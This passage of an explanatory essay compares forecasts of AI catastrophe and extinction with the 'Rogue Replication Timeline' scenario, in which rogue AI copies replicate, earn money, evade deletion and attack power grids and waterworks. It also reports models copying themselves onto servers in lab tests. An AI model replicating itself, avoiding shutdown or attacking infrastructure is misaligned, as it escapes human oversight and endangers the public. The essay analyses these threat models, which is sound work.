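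The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, did separate them. It defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and counted a population below 5,000 as extinction. The participants included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. These were their median estimates for AI by 2100:

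| Group | Catastrophe | Extinction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 2.13 per cent | 0.38 per cent |
| AI experts | 12 per cent | 3 per cent |

Both groups thought a catastrophe was at least four times as likely as extinction, so most of the risk they saw was of a catastrophe that some people would survive. The survivors might still lose control permanently, which the tournament's two categories don't capture. The estimates also don't show how capable the groups thought the AI would have to be. They are old too, and both groups had given AI less than a 10 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but it did win gold by then.

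A 2024 follow-up by the same institute dealt more directly with replication. It brought together 11 sceptics, whose median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12 per cent, and 11 people concerned about AI, whose median was 20 per cent. The researchers looked for questions whose answers before 2030 would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, but the participants expected the answer to close only a small part of the gap. Most of their disagreement was about what would happen later.

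### A hundred thousand rogue AIs by November 2026

One scenario from 2025 can now be compared with events. The *Rogue Replication Timeline* is an alternative version of *AI 2027*, a well-known story about rapid progress towards superintelligence. In the alternative, an AI capable of replicating on its own appears in early 2026, and a wave of rogue AIs begins around the middle of the year, after a developer releases the weights of a sufficiently capable model. By November about 100,000 copies are running:

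| Goal | Share | Number of copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earning money | 70 per cent | 70,000 |
| Cyberwarfare | 20 per cent | 20,000 |
| Miscellaneous | 7 per cent | 7,000 |
| Destruction | 3 per cent | 3,000 |

The destructive copies attack power grids, waterworks and ports. Most attacks fail, because the copies hack only about as well as human professionals, but some succeed against poorly defended targets such as disaster relief operations.

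The scenario was roughly right about models' hacking ability. At least under laboratory conditions, models learned to break into a server and leave a working copy of themselves there at about the time described in the scenario, and the best models are now better hackers than its rogue AIs. The intruders at Monterrey's water utility also failed to reach the industrial controls, though people directed that attack.

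No population of rogue AIs as large as the scenario's is known, and somebody would probably have noticed 100,000 copies. In the scenario, most rogue AIs start with money from the people who release them, and perhaps few people have wanted to release and fund one. It may also be harder for a rogue AI to earn enough to keep running, or to stay hidden, than the scenario assumes. The lack of a known population doesn't show which explanation is right.

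A scenario has to pick one number and one date for each event. These need not be its author's median forecast, and the author could have thought many other outcomes just as likely. The absence of the scenario's rogue population in November 2026 therefore doesn't refute the general idea, but it does count against the view that large rogue populations follow within months once AI can replicate itself.

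Even in this story, rogue AIs of roughly human ability don't defeat humanity. According to a reply beneath it, models this capable need so much computing power that no more than a few million rogue copies could run. The deadliest plan in early 2027 is a terrorist group's attempt to build a biological weapon with a leaked model, and slow laboratory work delays it for months. The great powers finally cooperate because of the threat from a much more capable AI.

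A small increase in deletions would also reverse the scenario's growth. The number of copies rises from 100,000 to about a million in roughly five months, or about 1.5 per cent a day, so it would have shrunk if people had found and deleted an extra 2 per cent of the copies each day.
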